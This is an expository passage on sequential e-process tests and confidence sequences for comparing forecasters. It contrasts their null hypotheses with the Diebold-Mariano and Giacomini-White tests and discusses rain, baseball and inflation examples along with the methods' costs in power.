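The same argument gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that contain $\Delta_t$ at every date simultaneously with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The one-sided 5% test rejects when the lower limit of a 90% confidence sequence rises above zero. Testing both directions at a total level of 5% requires a threshold of 40 for each.

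The method does not control false rejections in a test of the unconditional mean. In the autoregressive example, the sum of the loss differentials has nine times the variance it would have if they were independent. With a bet size tuned to a long planned sample, the e-process reaches 20 at some date in about 57% of samples, although the long-run mean is zero. These rejections are correct about the average of the $m_t$, but they are wrong as evidence that the candidate is better in general. Long memory causes the same problem.

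### How the null hypotheses differ

Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, had earlier built e-values, the single-number counterparts of e-processes, for forecasts of yes-or-no events. Suppose the benchmark gives a 30% chance of rain and the candidate gives 50%. Under squared loss, the candidate has the lower expected loss exactly when the true probability of rain is above the midpoint, 40%. The analyst bets on a probability above 40%, such as 45%. Rain multiplies the analyst's capital by $0.45/0.40 = 1.125$, and a dry day multiplies it by $0.55/0.60 \approx 0.917$. The expected factor is exactly 1 if the true probability is 40% and below 1 if it is lower.

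Henzi and Ziegel's null hypothesis is that the benchmark is at least as good as the candidate at every date. Choe and Ramdas give an example in which the candidate is better by 0.1 every seventh day and worse by 1 on all other days. The candidate is worse by 0.84 on average, but a powerful test will reject this null because the candidate is sometimes better.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports |
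|---|---|---|
| Diebold-Mariano, one-sided | The unconditional mean of $d_t$ is at most zero | The candidate is better in general |
| Giacomini-White, conditional | $m_t = 0$ at every date | Accuracy differed at some date, in either direction |
| Henzi and Ziegel | $m_t \le 0$ at every date | The candidate had the lower expected loss on at least one date |
| Choe and Ramdas | $\Delta_t \le 0$ at every date | The candidate was better on average up to the date of rejection |

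Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge that their null is strong and recommend it for comparing a new method with an established benchmark, where the new method should, at a minimum, beat the benchmark in some situations.

### What repeated looks do to ordinary tests

Henzi and Ziegel simulated a one-sided t-test at the 5% level with 600 independent observations and two equally accurate forecasts. An analyst who also checked after 150, 300 and 450 observations and stopped at the first significant result rejected the null hypothesis 12% of the time.

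Choe and Ramdas ran a similar one-sided simulation with 10,000 rounds and two forecasts equally far from the true probability. The Diebold-Mariano and Giacomini-White tests did not reject when applied once at the end. When they were applied after every round, the chance of at least one false rejection passed 5% after about 100 rounds for Diebold-Mariano and about 1,000 for Giacomini-White, and kept rising. For the confidence sequence, that chance stayed below 5%.

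In another simulation, the true probabilities jumped every 2,000 rounds, and the candidate's average advantage turned from positive to negative partway through. The confidence sequence always contained the true $\Delta_t$, which exceeds the guaranteed 95% coverage but also shows that the intervals are wider than necessary. The e-process grew large between rounds 2,000 and 6,000, while the candidate was ahead on average, and fell below 1 after its average advantage turned negative. Someone who stopped at round 5,000 would have correctly concluded that the candidate had been better up to then, but that result would not have predicted the later rounds.

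### Rain at three airports

Both papers use the same one-day-ahead forecasts of rain at European airports, so their methods can be compared directly. The candidates are an isotonic regression and a logistic model that convert the output of a weather model into a probability. The benchmark is the logistic model without the term for the weather model's uncertainty. Each airport has between 1,600 and 1,850 test days.

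| Airport and candidate | One-sided Diebold-Mariano p-value | Henzi and Ziegel, e-value | Choe and Ramdas, e-process at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels, isotonic | 0.00001 | above 100 | above 100 |
| Brussels, logistic | 0.070 | above 100 | 1.08 |
| Frankfurt, isotonic | 0.021 | above 100 | 1.28 |
| Frankfurt, logistic | 0.000003 | above 100 | above 100 |
| Zurich, logistic | 0.0003 | 62 | above 100 |

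The logistic model's average gain in Brussels was only 0.001, and Henzi and Ziegel attribute their large e-value to the difference between the null hypotheses. There is strong evidence that the logistic model was sometimes better, but little evidence that it was better on average.

For the isotonic regression in Frankfurt, the Diebold-Mariano test also rejects, so the different null is probably not the whole explanation. The test's p-value of 0.021 corresponds to a statistic of 2.03. Even under ideal conditions, an e-process cannot exceed $e^{2.03^2/2} = 7.8$ at that date, well below 20.

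### Baseball forecasts

Choe and Ramdas also compared probability forecasts for all 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, with FiveThirtyEight's forecasts as the benchmark and the probabilities implied by Las Vegas betting odds as the candidate. Under squared loss, the 95% confidence sequence at the last game put the odds' average advantage between 0.0006 and 0.0027. It favoured the odds from about the 10,000th game onwards. The e-process for the null that the odds are no better reached 2,979, far above the 20 needed to reject at the 5% level.

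They did not run the Diebold-Mariano test on these games, but it would almost certainly give the same result. An e-process can reach 2,979 only if the ordinary statistic, without a correction for autocorrelation, is at least about 4.0, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of at most 0.00003. With 25,165 games, the sequential method detects an advantage of about 0.0016 per game, less than a fifth of the odds' advantage over a forecast of 50% for every game.

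### The costs

#### Bounded losses

The formula for $E_t$ needs a limit on how large $d_t$ can be, and a loose limit weakens the test. Suppose 1,000 loss differentials have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The ordinary statistic is 3.2, with a p-value of 0.0008. Squared loss on a probability allows differentials of up to 1 in either direction. With that limit, no single bet size, even one picked in hindsight, takes the e-process above 9.5. With a limit of 0.3, the best bet size gives 37. For a yes-or-no event, the differential can't exceed twice the gap between the forecasts, so a limit of 0.3 is justified if the forecasts are never more than 0.15 apart. Choe and Ramdas also allow the limit to change from date to date, provided the analyst knows it before each outcome.

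The limit on $\lambda$ also protects against large losses that have not yet appeared in the sample. For the incautious candidate described earlier, which gains 1 on most days and loses 99 on the rest, $c$ is 198, so $\lambda$ is below 1/198. Even 500 gains in a row cannot raise the e-process above $e^{500/198} = 12.5$, so the test cannot reject within 500 days.

Squared errors of inflation or output forecasts have no upper bound. For these, Choe and Ramdas suggest an asymptotic confidence sequence, which is only approximately valid and requires slightly more than two finite moments and an average conditional variance that converges to a positive value. For unbounded scores on yes-or-no events, such as the logarithmic score, they normalise each differential so that it is bounded on one side. This is enough for a one-sided test in favour of the candidate, but it changes the weight on each date.

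#### Lower power

Under ideal conditions, with normal noise, a known variance and a bet size tuned to the planned sample, the e-process reaches 20 at the end only if the ordinary statistic is at least $\sqrt{2\log 20} = 2.45$, compared with 1.645 for a fixed-sample test. If the candidate's true advantage is 2.5 standard errors, the e-process reaches 20 at some point about 66% of the time, while the fixed-sample test rejects 80% of the time. Restoring 80% power takes about 40% more observations, and more if the bet size is poorly tuned or the limit on $d_t$ is loose.

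Choe and Ramdas argue that sequential methods do not necessarily need larger samples. In their supporting simulation, the candidate's advantage appeared abruptly after about 7,000 rounds, and all the p-values fell to zero at nearly the same time. That simulation gives little evidence about small advantages. Henzi and Ziegel found that their e-values had less power than the Diebold-Mariano test when its assumptions held, and that the gap widened for forecasts two and three steps ahead.

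#### Forecasts several steps ahead

The outcome of an $h$-step forecast is observed only $h$ periods later, so consecutive surprises overlap and are no longer martingale differences. The usual remedy is to split the series into $h$ subsequences, each containing every $h$th forecast, and compute a separate e-process for each.

Combining the subsequences requires a higher threshold. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, average the highest value that each subsequence has reached and multiply the threshold by $e\log h$, where $e$ is 2.718. At the 5% level, the threshold rises from 20 to 60 for three-step forecasts and to 135 for twelve-step forecasts. When they score forecasts by the rank of the outcome, they also hold the first ten e-values of every subsequence at 1 to stabilise the estimates, which takes ten years with monthly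 data and a 12-month horizon. They test whether the stated probabilities are reliable and do not compare two forecasters, but a comparison has the same problem of splitting the data.

A test of Choe and Ramdas's null has to use the smallest e-value across the subsequences, because an overall average of at most zero guarantees only that at least one subsequence has an average of at most zero. In the three-day-ahead comparison of the two logistic models in Frankfurt, the Diebold-Mariano p-value is 0.000005 but the smallest e-value is 0.84. The average of the e-values is more than 100, but it tests the stricter null that the candidate is no better on average in any subsequence. Rejecting that null could mean only that the candidate was better on every third day.

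### Recent extensions

Choe and Ramdas (2024, revised 2026) address a related problem in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*. An e-process that is valid for someone who sees only part of the information may not be valid for someone who uses all of it to decide when to stop. They show how to restore validity with a logarithmic loss of evidence, and prove that, in a formal sense, such an adjustment is necessary.

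Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues extend the approach from two forecasters to many in *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024, revised 2026). They keep a running set of models that, with a chosen probability, contains the best ones at all times.

*Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) covers a narrower case, comparing a predictive distribution with a corrected version that the analyst specifies in advance. It measures evidence by taking the ratio of the probabilities the two distributions assign to each outcome and multiplying these ratios over time. The null is that the original distribution is right, so a rejection does not show that the correction lowers the average of some other loss.

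For multi-step forecasts, *Self-normalized tests for multistep conditional predictive ability* (2026) replaces the HAC estimate with a measure of the range of the cumulative sum of the loss differentials, which avoids choosing a bandwidth. But it is a fixed-sample test, so it doesn't allow repeated looks at the data.

### When the costs are worth paying

Sequential tests suit an analyst who scores frequent one-step forecasts with a bounded loss and may act on the results at any time as they arrive. Examples include daily rain probabilities and sports forecasts. *e-Values for Real-Time Residential Electricity Demand Forecast Model Selection* (2024) applies the average-score method to a continuous stream of household electricity demand forecasts.

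The method offers little for 40 quarters of inflation forecasts made four quarters ahead, because squared error is unbounded and the sample splits into four subsequences of ten forecasts each. A fixed-smoothing Diebold-Mariano test is a better choice if the evaluation date is fixed, the claim concerns the unconditional mean, and the test's assumptions are plausible.

An analyst who plans only a few looks can also divide the 5% among them. Four tests at 1.25% each have a normal critical value of 2.24, below the 2.45 that an e-process needs even under ideal conditions. The total chance of a false rejection is then at most 5% if each test has the correct size.
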